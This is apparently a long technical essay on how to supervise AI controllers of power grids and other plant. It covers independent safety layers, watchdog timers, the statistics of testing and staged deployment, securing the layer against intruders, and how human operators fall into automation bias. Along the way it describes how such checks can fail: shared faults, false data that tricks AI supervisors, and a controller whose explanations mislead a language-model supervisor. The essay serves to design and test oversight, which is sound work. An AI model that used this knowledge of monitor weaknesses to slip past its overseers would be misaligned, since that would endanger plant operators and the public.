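On 14 August 2003, about 50 million people in the north-eastern United States and Ontario lost power. A US-Canadian task force traced the start to Ohio, where alarm software at the utility FirstEnergy had stalled shortly after 14:14. The operators didn't know this and took the absence of alarms to mean that the grid was healthy.

When FirstEnergy's main server failed at 14:41, the alarm software moved automatically to a backup server, still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08 but did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working. The regional coordinator, MISO, should have provided a second check, but its program for estimating the state of the grid was not working for most of the afternoon. The program had lacked data on a line outage, and the analyst who corrected this forgot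 to set it to run automatically again. Between 15:05 and 15:41, three of FirstEnergy's high-voltage lines sagged into trees and disconnected. The cascade began soon after 16:00.

A second copy of the layer, running the same software on the same data, protects against a broken computer but not against a fault in the software or data. The plant also has to respond when the layer stops working. Engineers can have the layer signal a simple timer after every completed check, and the timer disconnects the AI if the signal is late. The signal has to show that the check works, not only that the server is running, which is all FirstEnergy's technicians had confirmed. One way to do this is to send the layer a test command every few minutes that it should refuse, on a path that cannot reach the equipment, and raise an alarm if the command passes.

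### The layer as a target

In 2017, intruders put malicious software on the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. A US indictment unsealed in 2022 charges an employee of a Russian government research institute. It alleges that the software was meant to stop the safety system from working while everything appeared normal. Instead, the software caused a fault, and the safety system shut the plant down twice. The manufacturer found that someone had left a key switch on the controllers in the position that allows reprogramming.

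An intruder who wants to damage a plant has a strong reason to disable its protection first. If a grid relies on a supervisory layer to stop an AI from overloading it, that layer will need better security than the AI. According to BSI, the draft of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious and unauthorised acts in the hazard analysis. In *CYBER and IEC61511*, de Salis argues that a plant needs genuinely independent barriers as well as a secure network. An overflow pipe is one such barrier, because it has no software to attack.

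The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partner agencies is voluntary. Several of its measures would help to protect a layer:

- Data moves out of the operational network to the AI, preferably through one-way transfer and an audited buffer, and the AI has no standing access back in.
- New remote connections pass through the checkpoints that the operator already uses.
- The logs record the AI under an identity of its own, so that investigators can distinguish its actions from those of people and other machines.
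- Suppliers disclose where their products contain AI, and the operator controls when to switch it off.
- Every process that uses AI can revert to ordinary automation or manual control.

One-way flow suits an AI that forecasts or advises, but an AI controller has to send commands back. The operator can run the AI inside the operational network with no connection to the internet. If the AI stays outside, the operator can limit the inward path to messages of a fixed length, such as 48 numbers for 48 generators, and have the layer discard everything else. An intruder who took over the AI could still send bad numbers, which the layer is designed to catch, but would find it much harder to send a program or a new setting. Changes to the limits should never use this path, and should require a physical key at the layer and the approval of two people.

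### The price of a separate model

A layer with its own simple model avoids the AI's modelling errors but usually must be more cautious. In the dispatch example, plant G1 may send up to 150 MW to the town, because either circuit must be able to carry all of it if the other fails. Suppose the AI's detailed grid model predicts the flow to within 2 MW, and a simple independent model predicts it to within 8 MW. The layer must subtract its model's error from the limit, so it would allow 148 MW with the detailed model but only 142 MW with the simple one. Moving those 6 MW to the more expensive plant costs $180 an hour. If the limit restricts the schedule for 1,000 hours a year, independence costs $180,000 a year.

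A compromise is to use both models. The layer holds G1 to 148 MW according to the detailed model, and rejects any schedule for which the simple model predicts more than 158 MW. A correct schedule never triggers this second check, because the simple model errs by at most 8 MW, so the compromise still saves the $180 an hour. But if the detailed model is badly wrong, the true flow could reach 166 MW without triggering the second check. That is acceptable if the circuits can carry 170 MW for long enough to correct the schedule.

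A simple model can also miss a danger entirely rather than overestimate it. The DC model can't detect voltage problems, for example, and no margin on line flows makes up for that. Training the AI in a simulator built on the layer's own model makes this worse, because the AI can learn to save money in dangerous ways that neither the simulator nor the layer would detect. The simulator should therefore be more detailed than the layer's model, and engineers should test the AI and the layer together on a different simulator.

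Bansal and colleagues measured the drawback of strict separation in driving simulations. A car had to drive past an obstacle in the next lane that its AI had failed to detect. A strictly separate safety layer could not determine which lane the obstacle was in, so the car braked to a halt in nine runs out of ten. When the layer could use the AI's lane detection, the car finished seven runs out of ten. The car did not hit the obstacle in either version.

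The proof holds only if any AI output the layer uses neither feeds into the supervised function nor depends on it. For example, a layer that checks obstacle detection can use the AI's lane detection, but a layer that checks dispatch schedules could not use the AI's demand forecast, because the schedule depends on the forecast.

This definition of independence leaves out common causes of failure. In the experiment, one neural network detected both lanes and obstacles using the same camera and laser scanner, so a dirty sensor could spoil both outputs even though neither depends on the other. Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors never fail, and their guarantee does not cover a simultaneous failure of both functions. The experiment shows that sharing information can make a layer much less obstructive, but it gives no evidence of how often a shared fault would defeat the layer.

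### Whether a second AI can be the supervisor

The case for a second AI is that simple rules cover only hazards someone has written down. An AI trained on years of grid data might have flagged the strange voltage swings on the morning of the Spanish blackout, when most of the usual limits had not been breached. It could also use information that a formula can't, such as a maintenance note showing that a crew is still working on a line the controller is trying to reconnect. CISA expects that some software safety thresholds may shift from fixed values to detecting unusual patterns as operators gain experience. Saman Zonouz's laboratory at Georgia Tech already combines AI with knowledge of power system operations to detect attacks in near real time, according to the university's *GT Cybersecurity Expert Helping to Chart the Future of AI* (2026).

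The same laboratory has shown in several studies that false data can trick AI systems. If the supervisor is a language model that reads the controller's explanations, those explanations can also mislead it. A second AI also brings back the problem the layer was supposed to solve, because nobody can fully verify it either.

Two AI systems may also fail together, as two of the three neural networks in Afrin and Ardakanian's dispatch tests did under extreme weather and light load. Those two had different designs but were not independent, because both failed in the same unfamiliar conditions. A supervisor trained on the same historical data as the controller would probably be least reliable when the controller most needed supervision.

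The best use of a second AI is to let it refuse commands but never approve them. A command would have to pass the simple layer first, and the AI supervisor could then still stop it. If the AI supervisor failed, the simple layer would still protect the plant, provided that nobody had loosened that layer's limits because a second check existed. Each wrong refusal would trigger the fallback, however. If the controller sent a new schedule every five minutes, a supervisor that wrongly refused 1% of them would trigger the fallback about three times a day, which an operator could probably tolerate. At ten commands a second, the same error rate would trigger it about every ten seconds.

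Engineers could reasonably let a very small neural network approve commands if they can test every possible case. A network with two inputs, each rounded to one of 1,000 values, has only a million cases, so they could test them all and then treat the network as a lookup table. The rounding would have to leave enough margin, and every entry in the table would have to be safe.

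## Testing the layer and putting it into service

An engineer can test all of a million-entry lookup table, but a layer that models a whole grid has too many possible inputs to test each one. The evidence for it has to combine proof, sampled tests and experience in service. Before choosing the tests, the operator has to decide how often a dangerous command may get through, because that figure determines how much testing is enough.

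### How often a dangerous command gets through

Dispatch every five minutes means 288 decisions a day, or 105,120 a year. Suppose that one proposal in 1,000 is dangerous and that the layer misses one in 1,000 of those. The AI then makes about 105 dangerous proposals a year, and the number that reach the equipment is

$$105{,}120 \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \approx 0.105$$

a year, or one every nine and a half years.

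Multiplying the two rates assumes that the layer is no more likely to fail when the AI has failed. Common-cause failures break this assumption. If a single fault makes both the AI and the layer fail in 1% of the dangerous cases, about one dangerous command a year gets through for that reason alone.

| Layer's own miss rate | Share of dangerous cases in which one fault misleads both | Dangerous commands passed per year | Average wait |
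|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | None | 0.105 | 9.5 years |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 1.16 | 10 months |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1.06 | 11 months |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.21 | 4.8 years |

With shared faults at 1%, making the layer ten times as accurate adds about a month to the average wait, while removing 90% of the shared faults adds about four years. An operator in this position should spend money on a second gauge or a separate source of line ratings before improving the layer's accuracy.

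The averages also don't show that dangerous proposals can cluster on one day. If a dispatch controller met conditions as unfamiliar as the changed inertia in Shamseldein's simulation, and every proposal it made that day was dangerous, the layer would receive 288 dangerous proposals instead of the usual one every three or four days. The risk of a miss that day would equal the risk over nearly three ordinary years.

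A schedule that breaks the N-1 rule does harm only if something fails while it is in force. In the two-plant example, with each circuit failing once a year, the chance of a failure in any given five minutes is about 1 in 53,000. The layer could miss such schedules for years without anyone noticing. But a command that pushes the voltage too high can disconnect plants within seconds. The operator therefore needs a separate target for each kind of hazard.

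### How many tests a miss rate needs

If a layer misses a fraction $p$ of dangerous commands, the chance that it gets through $n$ independent tests without a miss is $(1-p)^n$. Engineers can rule out, with 95% confidence, any rate at which a clean result would have had less than a 5% chance. The boundary is

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{which gives} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A miss rate of one in 1,000 therefore needs about 3,000 tests without a miss. If the plan allows for one miss, it needs about 4,700.

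Only dangerous commands count as tests here, since even a layer that let every command through would handle a harmless one correctly. If engineers fix a fault, they have to restart the count, because the repaired layer is a new layer. It needs 3,000 fresh cases, since repeating the old ones mostly shows that the engineers fixed those cases.

At 105 dangerous proposals a year, collecting 3,000 in service would take more than 28 years. Engineers therefore have to create nearly all of them, and the main weakness of the calculation is that the created cases may not resemble real ones.

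The test cases may be less independent than they look. If all 3,000 come from ten storms, each cut into five-minute intervals, the evidence is closer to ten tests than to 3,000. Ten tests without a miss rule out only miss rates above 26%.

The mix of test cases can also be wrong. Suppose that 2,990 of the cases are overloaded lines and ten are excessive voltages, and the layer catches them all. The result supports a miss rate of no more than one in 1,000 for overloads, but only no more than 26% for voltages. If one in ten of the real dangerous proposals concerns voltage, the overall miss rate could be about 2.7%, which is 27 times the target. A test set drawn up for the Spanish grid before April 2025 could easily have had a similar mix.

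The gap between test cases and real ones can be large. Park and colleagues found this with real snapshots of the Korean grid, and Hook and colleagues found it with recorded flights of light aircraft.

Ordinary tests also leave out shared faults. A test that gives the layer correct inputs measures only the layer's own miss rate. Engineers have to corrupt the inputs that the AI and the layer share, such as a line rating or a voltage reading, and see whether the layer notices. This shows what happens when a shared fault occurs, but the best source for how often it occurs is the plant's maintenance records.

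### Unnecessary interventions and the record of protection relays

A layer also fails when it blocks a harmless command. If it wrongly refuses 1% of them, it makes about 1,050 unnecessary interventions a year, or ten out of every eleven. The correction in the two-plant example costs $2,100 an hour, or $175 for a five-minute interval, so 1,050 unnecessary corrections cost about $184,000 a year. Each refusal also brings the fallback into use, which has risks of its own.

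Refusals of harmless commands are much easier to measure than missed dangers because harmless commands are plentiful. Engineers can run a year of the operators' past commands through the layer. They know what happened after each command, so for each refusal they can work out whether the layer was too strict or the operators had taken a risk without knowing it.

Protection relays give an idea of what error rates are realistic. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces reliability standards for the continent's grid, counts a "misoperation" whenever a protection system fails to act, acts too late or acts without need. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) records 1,085 misoperations against 19,370 operations in 2024, a rate of 5.6%, down from 6.4% in 2020. Regional figures suggest little has changed since 2024. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report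 Q4 2025* gives a rate of 4.3% for the western grid in the last quarter of 2025. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* puts the Midwest region's rate at nearly 6% for 2024 and projects a similar rate for 2025.

The fair comparison for the relays' 5.6% is with the layer's interventions, not its miss rate of one in 1,000. The figure includes both kinds of error, and Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *NERC MISOPS* found that unnecessary trips were by far the largest category. On NERC's measure, a layer with 1,050 unnecessary interventions and 105 correct ones has a misoperation rate of 91%. To match the relays, it could make only about six unnecessary interventions a year, or one for every 17,000 harmless commands. That standard is demanding and perhaps unfair, because a short circuit is usually much easier to recognise than a schedule slightly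 over a limit.

The rate also depends on how often protection has to act. In the north-east, it rose to about 12% in 2024 because misoperations increased and the total number of operations fell. Flooding and repeated failures of equipment awaiting repair contributed to the increase in misoperations. A layer's rate could also get worse if the AI improved and sent it fewer dangerous commands to refuse, so the operator should track the counts as well as the rate.

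For testing, the causes of misoperations matter more than their rate. ReliabilityFirst's *2025 Misoperation Assessment* (2025), which covers one of NERC's six regions from 2020 to 2024, traces 39% of misoperations to human mistakes in settings, logic, design or site work, and 44% to equipment. The causes of the remaining 17% were unknown or did not fit a category. Some of the mistakes happened during installation or maintenance, when workers left test switches open or put settings into the wrong relay. One such mistake in 2024 stopped a protection system from disconnecting a generator on the 345-kilovolt grid during a fault. Preventing it required a test of the finished installation, because neither a proof of the relay's logic nor a simulation would have been enough.

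Misoperations tend to make a disturbance worse. Of the 60 transmission events that met NERC's reporting criteria in 2024, 34 involved at least one misoperation. The misoperations didn't necessarily cause those events, and some events may have become large enough to report only because protection failed as well. Still, existing safety devices fail often enough that the designers of a new layer shouldn't assume the relays underneath will catch whatever it misses.

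### From proof to control

The evidence builds up in seven steps, each of which exposes the system to something the previous step left out. The figures in the table are example criteria for a five-minute dispatch controller. Stewart and colleagues note that no widespread regulation covers AI in the electricity sector, so operators largely have to choose their own criteria.

| Step | Move on when | Go back when |
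|---|---|---|
| Proof of the layer's logic | The proof covers every state and proposal in the model, and a list states every assumption | Any later step contradicts an assumption |
| Simulation | The layer misses none of 3,000 realistic dangerous cases for each main hazard, and unnecessary refusals stay within budget | The layer misses one; engineers fix it and start again with new cases |
| Real hardware | Every check finishes on time under the heaviest load, and every deliberate fault leads to the fallback | A check is late, or a fault gets no response |
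| Running alongside the plant without control | Engineers can explain every refusal over a full year | Refusals appear that the simulation did not predict |
| Advice to operators | For three months, operators find no danger in proposals the layer has passed | They find one |
| Limited control | Six months pass without a miss, and the fallback works every time | One dangerous command gets through |
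| Wider control | The operator adds one plant or area at a time, repeating the previous test for each | A dangerous command gets through, or refusals rise without explanation |

**Proof.** Hobbs and colleagues distinguish verification, which checks whether engineers built the system right, from validation, which checks whether they built the right system. A proof is a form of verification. For the water tank, it can show that a switching point of 9.1 metres keeps the level below 10 metres if the valve stops the rise within three minutes. If the real valve takes four minutes, the water can reach 10.2 metres even though the proof is correct. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing down such assumptions, including those about sensor quality, delay and operating conditions, as contracts between components. Engineers then test each assumption in a later step, which here means timing the valve.

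**Simulation.** Two sets of cases are necessary. The first imitates real demands as closely as possible, and the rule of $3/n$ applies to it. The second comes from a search for failures, in which a program varies the proposed command and the state of the grid until it finds a command that the layer passes but a more detailed simulator rejects. The search finds faults much faster than random cases, but it does not measure how often they would occur. Zheng and colleagues add that a failure found in testing should go back into the proof, because it usually reveals a missing assumption. Both sets should test the AI, the layer and the fallback together.

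Engineers run the supervisory layer on the computer it will use in service and connect it to a simulator that produces the plant's signals in real time. They can then discover that one device reports volts and another kilovolts, that a positive number means charging for one battery and discharging for another, or that a check that usually takes 15 milliseconds sometimes takes 87. They can also cut cables and delay messages without endangering anyone.

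**Running alongside the plant.** The AI and the layer now receive live measurements, but the existing controller still runs the plant and the layer's output is not sent to it. A full year covers every season, but it can't show that dangerous misses are rare, because by the same rule a year without a miss supports only a rate below three a year. The trial is mainly useful for revealing unnecessary refusals and kinds of proposal that nobody thought of.

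This kind of trial also misses the cumulative effects of the AI's decisions, because they are never carried out. An AI that would have sold all the stored energy by six in the evening looks harmless if the existing controller has kept the real batteries charged. A simulation should therefore start from the real state of the plant every five minutes and let the AI run the simulated plant for the next several hours.

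**Advice.** Operators see the proposals that the layer has passed and decide whether to carry them out. When they reject one for a safety reason, engineers should check whether the layer should have blocked it. An absence of rejections is weaker evidence about the layer, since operators can get used to approving whatever appears on the screen.

**Limited control.** The operator can choose the AI's initial permissions so that even a complete failure of the layer does no harm. In the two-plant example, plant G1 may produce at most 150 MW. The ordinary schedule could hold it at 140 MW, and the AI could be allowed to move it by no more than 5 MW. A fixed stop in the plant's own controller, outside the layer, would enforce that range. Engineers could then set the layer to enforce a practice limit of 142 MW. If it lets through a command for 144 MW, they have found a real failure while the plant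 stays safely below 150 MW.

Going back after one miss is justified, even though a good layer will have one eventually, because an early miss is much more likely if there are shared faults. Suppose engineers consider it equally likely that there are no shared faults, with one miss every 9.5 years on average, or that shared faults mislead both components in 1% of dangerous cases. The chance of a miss in the first year is 10% without shared faults and 69% with them, so a miss in that year makes the odds about seven to one that they are present. A first year without a miss is much weaker evidence, making the odds only about three to one that there are no shared faults. It takes three such years to reach 23 to one.

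### Where AI controls or advises real plant

The best-known case of direct control is data centre cooling. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind used neural networks to recommend settings for the cooling equipment, and operators decided whether to apply them. In 2018, the companies announced that the AI was setting the equipment itself. Every five minutes, it read thousands of sensors and picked the settings it predicted would use the least energy within the safety limits.

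The safety measures resembled a supervisory layer. The AI discarded actions if its predictions about them were too uncertain. Its software checked the rest against limits the operators had written, and the data centre's own control system checked them again before carrying them out. Operators could exit AI control at any time, and the plant would return to its ordinary rules. Google also kept the AI within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety. Energy savings still grew from about 12% to about 30% over several months.

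This is a good precedent for moving from advice to control in stages, but weaker evidence of how well the layer worked, because the announcement did not include a count of refused or missed commands. Cooling is also a forgiving application, since temperatures change over minutes and damage from a bad setting would probably stay within one building.

A chemical plant in Japan introduced a learned controller in similar stages. The developers trained it in a simulator and checked it against past operating data. In early 2022, the control-system maker Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let it run a distillation column for 35 days, and the plant adopted it for regular use in 2023. Unlike the jobs in the dispatch examples, this one had been too difficult for conventional control, so operators had adjusted the column's valves by hand.

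#### Forecasts and advice in 2025 and 2026

Large electricity systems use AI mainly for tasks that don't directly control the grid. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which runs the grid for 90% of the Texas load, describes one tool that forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible customers, and another that flags unusual market prices. ERCOT lists real-time recommendations to operators as a possible use of machine learning.

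Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that the South Carolina utility Santee Cooper is working with Google on AI-driven forecasts. It also reports that an audit of utilities in New York warned of a "growing dependency" on AI. Stewart and colleagues describe a generative AI platform that Dairyland Power Cooperative introduced in 2025 and now offers to other rural cooperatives. Field inspectors can use it through augmented-reality glasses. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, reports that the US Energy Department is funding tools that would be used closer to the control room, including real-time support for operators.

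An operator who uses AI only for forecasts still needs some of these tests, in particular a comparison of each forecast with an independent one, because forecasts can affect how equipment is run. If an AI forecasts demand 200 MW too low, a conventional dispatch program will schedule 200 MW too little generation. A layer that checks the schedule against the same forecast will not detect the error, because the scheduled supply matches the forecast demand.

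#### Direct control in 2025 and 2026

Direct control is much rarer, and the most striking recent examples come from nuclear research. In *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control*, Patel (2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time, the first such experiment in the United States. A fixed program can also do this without AI, so the test is better evidence that a reactor can accept remote commands than that a learned controller can be trusted to send them.

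*Microsoft’s $60 Million Genesis Mission Commitment Puts Nuclear AI at the Center* (Larson, 2026) describes a more ambitious partnership between Microsoft and the US Energy Department, which uses AI to automate reactor control and to reduce licensing paperwork at national laboratories. It is a development programme and has no service record yet.

There is no comparable public example of an AI controller dispatching a transmission grid by itself. The evidence for that use still comes from the simulation step, apart from the real snapshots on which Park and colleagues tested their schedules. An operator going further would have to produce most of the evidence for the later steps without a precedent.

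### Monitoring and retesting

Most misses in dispatch would go unnoticed unless the operator looked for them. With the full AC model, checking 5,000 possible losses on a grid the size of Korea's takes almost five minutes, so one computer could recheck all 288 of a day's executed schedules in about 23 hours. Any schedule that fails the recheck is a miss, so engineers can count misses without waiting for an accident. The recheck should use separate grid data, or it will repeat the layer's mistakes.

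The weekly count of refusals needs an alarm level. A layer that intervenes 1,155 times a year averages about 22 interventions a week. If these were independent, chance alone would produce more than 36 in a week less than once in five years, so a count above 36 is a reasonable trigger for an investigation. Refusals tend to cluster, during a storm for instance, so the alarm will go off more often than this in practice, but the early warning justifies the extra alarms.

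Experience with relays suggests that reviewing failures helps reduce them. ReliabilityFirst reviews the relay misoperations in its region every quarter, and the annual total fell from 277 in 2016 to 133 in 2024. It believes the reviews helped, though companies were also replacing old equipment. It also warns against putting equipment back into service quickly after a failure without finding the cause, and then having the same failure again. Operators of AI controllers could easily fall into the same habit. NERC (2026) plans a yearly report that examines misoperations in depth, the first due by the end of 2026. Supervisory layers for AI have no such shared record, so each operator is likely to learn only from its own mistakes.

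How much to retest depends on what has changed.

*The AI.* Hobbs and colleagues are right that the proof of the layer still holds after any change to the AI, but the number of dangerous proposals that get through can change. If retraining raises the share of dangerous proposals from one in 1,000 to one in 100, ten times as many will get through the same layer. A new version should first run on saved grid states, then run alongside the plant, and then give advice for a period. This is harder for small utilities, which often buy AI inside a supplier's product and, as Stewart and colleagues point out, have little power to ask for adjustments. They should at least insist that the supplier tell them about every update to the AI.

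Any change to the layer, including a new value for a single limit, requires repeating the simulation and hardware tests. A change to the logic also requires a new proof. The last test has to come after the workers have finished and closed the cabinet, because the relay record shows how often they leave something in the wrong position. This test can simply involve sending the installed layer commands it should refuse, with the equipment disconnected.

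When a new line or power station joins the grid, engineers need to update the layer's data and compare its predicted flows with metered ones. Other changes come without notice. In 2025, data centres twice cut their own demand by more than 1,000 MW, and many other times by more than 100 MW, according to the American Public Power Association's (2026) summary of NERC's latest reliability report. A sudden loss of demand raises the grid's frequency, and often its voltage. Testing a layer against the sudden loss of a large power station would not prepare it for this, because losing a power station makes the frequency fall. After the first such loss of demand on their own grid, engineers should return the AI to giving advice only, add versions of the event with different sizes and locations to the test cases, and run the simulations again.

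## What the human operator can and cannot do

A control-room operator can approve each command, watch the AI and override it, set the limits in advance, or take over after a fallback. Which of these is possible depends mostly on the time available. For example, when an AI controller goes back to only giving advice, a person decides on each command again. That works for a dispatch schedule, which allows minutes to think, but not for a voltage that leaves its band in a fraction of a second.

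### How much time each role needs

Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, compare decisions in power grids, railways and air traffic control. For grids they use a simple measure of urgency, the last time to decide, which is the deadline minus the time the remedy takes:

$$t_{\text{decide}} = t_{\text{deadline}} - t_{\text{remedy}}.$$

Faster equipment may help an operator's judgement more than a better screen would, because it leaves more time to decide. Suppose an overloaded line will sag far enough in ten minutes to trip. If the only remedy is a gas plant that needs seven minutes to relieve the line, the operator has to decide within three. With a charged battery that responds in seconds, the operator has nearly the full ten.

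The times people need in this table are rough estimates.

| Role | Time the person needs | Works for | Fails for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving each command | A minute or more per command | Dispatch every five minutes, line switching | Frequency control at ten commands a second |
| Watching, with power to override | Seconds to minutes, once they have noticed | A filling tank, a line that heats slowly | The last 27 seconds before the Spanish blackout |
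| Setting the limits | Days or weeks, in advance | Commands at any speed | Hazards that nobody listed |
| Taking over after a fallback | Perhaps ten minutes to understand the situation | A fallback that holds for half an hour | A fallback that runs out first |

In Zhou and Zhu's simulated microgrid, the unfiltered voltage broke its limit within 0.2 seconds, about as long as a person takes to press a button after seeing a light. Large grids can also change too fast for people. ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026) describes a NERC alert about sudden drops in demand from computing centres and about oscillations that develop in seconds, "leaving little or no room for real-time responses". In such cases, people can help only by setting limits and arranging automatic responses beforehand.

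Some railways are considering a similar division of work. In the most automated design that Mussi and colleagues describe, the software reschedules trains by itself, while supervisors review its performance and adjust settings such as which trains have priority.

Requiring an operator's approval suits slower decisions. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) turns an AI agent trained to run a grid alone into an assistant that monitors for overloads and lost lines and recommends actions in less than three seconds. The operator examines the recommended actions, confirms one, and then sees the resulting state of the grid.

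The AI's speed doesn't help if the operator has too much to read. Suppose the layer takes one minute of a five-minute interval to check a schedule, and the power stations need the result a minute ahead. That leaves the operator 180 seconds to review the schedule, or 3.6 seconds for each of 50 stations. An operator can't study all of them in that time, so the screen should show the largest changes first.

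The utility could also require approval less often. CISA suggests safety thresholds at which a person steps in when an AI is changing control logic. For dispatch, the AI might change each plant's output by up to 5 MW on its own, while larger changes would need approval. The utility would also need to cap the total change over an hour, or the AI could change a plant's output by 60 MW in twelve steps without asking anyone.

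### Who has the final say

In its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations, NERC said the operator should have the final say on AI-generated actions. CISA also favoured a person in the loop in its December 2025 guidance, but warned that when an AI directly influences control, problems can escalate before operators notice them. In May 2026, CISA and five partner agencies published separate guidance on AI agents, *Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services*.

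For dispatch, the two positions agree. For fast control, they conflict if "final say" means approving each command, because CISA's warning describes the case where nobody can do that. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, offer a way to resolve this by separating control from oversight. Control prevents failures before or while they happen, while oversight detects failures, corrects them or creates reasons to avoid them. Their example of a system too fast for human oversight is a fuel injector pump, where engineers define strict limits and a program enforces them. On a grid, the final say over frequency control can only mean that people choose the limits, decide when the AI may run and can turn it off.

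Manheim and Homewood warn that a person whose job is to approve predetermined decisions may provide only "a veneer of human oversight". This is also a legal concern because the EU's AI Act relies on human oversight. A utility that counts approval as a safety measure should therefore be able to show that its operators catch bad commands.

### How often approval would catch a mistake

At the error rates used for testing, about one schedule in a million is dangerous and still gets past the layer. An operator who works 180 twelve-hour shifts a year, with 144 schedules per shift, would see one about every 39 years. If a single fault misleads both the AI and the layer in 1% of dangerous cases, the interval falls to about three and a half years, which is still a very long time to stay alert.

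People also search less carefully when a machine is searching too. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft while watching a set of gauges. Some had a computer aid that told them when something needed attention. On the few events the aid failed to announce, students with the aid responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended something wrong, students followed it 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the students knew the gauges were reliable.

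If those figures held for the grid, an operator who checks schedules independently would cut missed dangers by a factor of about 33, while one who relies on the layer's approval would cut them by a factor of only 2.4. The real difference could be larger or smaller, because the students were not trained operators but also encountered problems far more often, which helped keep them alert.

Training doesn't seem to remove the effect. In 2005, Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested experienced air traffic controllers with an aid that predicted conflicts between aircraft. A reliable aid improved their performance and reduced their workload, but when the aid was imperfect, they were better at detecting a particular conflict without it.

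Operators can also trust a machine too little. Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn recorded how air traffic controllers solved conflicts, and later showed them their own solutions disguised as a computer's advice. The controllers rejected about a quarter of these solutions. A rejected proposal is therefore weak evidence that the layer has missed a danger, so engineers should ask the operator why before they change anything.

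There is less evidence from control rooms. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (2024) found that participants whose actions stayed closer to an AI's recommendations rated its help more highly, and that those who paid more attention to the advice were more aware of the situation. These are correlations, so good advice may have improved people's awareness, or people who understood the situation may have recognised good advice. Neither finding shows what operators do when the advice is wrong.

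#### Making approval a real check

One remedy is to make people work with the numbers behind a suggestion. *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems* (2023) tested this with an AI that suggested trajectories and sometimes made mistakes. Participants who had to interact with the numbers understood the situation better and performed better than those who only looked at the suggestion, though they found the experience less pleasant. The task was simple and the participants were novices. The researchers also designed the AI's errors to be detectable, and errors that get past a supervisory layer would probably be harder to spot.

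Another remedy is to give human operators several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes GridOptions, a tool in a transmission operator's control room that suggests ways to prevent overloaded lines over the next 24 hours. It presents several options with evidence for and against them. This should reduce both blind trust and blanket rejection, but the paper doesn't measure the tool's effect on the people using it. They keep full control, and they have plenty of time to compare the options because the tool works a day ahead.

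A utility can also plant mistakes for operators to find. Airport security systems add pictures of fake weapons to X-ray images to keep screeners alert and measure how many they find. A control room could insert one dangerous schedule into each shift, with no way for it to reach the equipment. Operators would then be looking for one bad schedule in 144 rather than one in a million, and the utility would learn their detection rate. The planted schedules have to vary, and include errors the layer can't detect, or operators will learn to recognise the fakes.

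An operator can help most by adding information the layer lacks, such as a plant manager's report of a strange vibration or news that a storm has arrived early. Checking 17,000 limits is better left to a computer. The approval screen should prompt the operator for the missing information, because redoing the layer's calculations would mostly reproduce its errors.

### What AI4REALNET has found

The European project AI4REALNET studies these questions in electricity, rail and air traffic control. It has a budget of about €4 million, runs from October 2023 to March 2027, and includes the grid operators RTE and TenneT. It considers three arrangements: full human control, people and AI learning from each other, and full AI control.

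The project has so far produced mainly tools and test methods. CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a progress report covering the year to September 2025, lists 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios, and protocols for measuring workload and trust. It reports no results from tests with operators, so it provides no evidence that the tools improve their decisions.

*AINETUS* (Bessa, 2026) describes the software the project is assembling. One screen shows operators the grid, risk warnings and suggestions they can adopt. Another component tries to predict when the AI agent will fail. The partners planned to combine the parts on a computer at RTE in April 2026.

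Failure prediction could be the most valuable part, because it gives the operator more time. Suppose an operator needs eight minutes to understand the grid and the fallback holds for only five. A warning five minutes before the AI fails would give the operator ten minutes, two more than needed. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe an earlier design in which the AI raises an alarm in advance when it has little confidence in its actions. But an AI can be confident and wrong, so the layer still has to be ready for a failure without warning.

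### The hardest cases and the least practice

*Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge about process plants and aircraft, still describes the problem well. Bainbridge argues that designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they don't know how to automate, which are usually the hardest. The operator also has to monitor the machine and take over when it fails, although people are bad at watching for rare events for long periods. Taking over requires manual skill, which fades without use, and a current understanding of the plant, which people build up by controlling it. Operators get less practice as automation improves, so the most successful systems may require the most spending on operator training.

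A supervisory layer handles the AI's ordinary mistakes by itself and leaves people the cases in which no available command is good enough. Suppose it intervenes 1,155 times a year and one intervention in 200 leaves a problem it can't solve. That makes about six such cases a year. If six people take turns at the desk, each will face roughly one a year, with little warning and a grid already close to its limits.

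There is good evidence that relying on automation weakens thinking skills more than manual ones. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with parts of the automation turned off. The pilots could still scan instruments and fly by hand reasonably well. They had more trouble keeping track of their position, working out the next navigation step and recognising instrument failures. A grid operator needs the same kind of thinking skills, because deciding which breaker to open is harder than opening it.

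Evidence from medicine suggests that a skill can weaken within months of people starting to work with AI. A 2025 study examined records from four Polish centres that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths during colonoscopies. Doctors working without the AI detected precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before its introduction and in 22% afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

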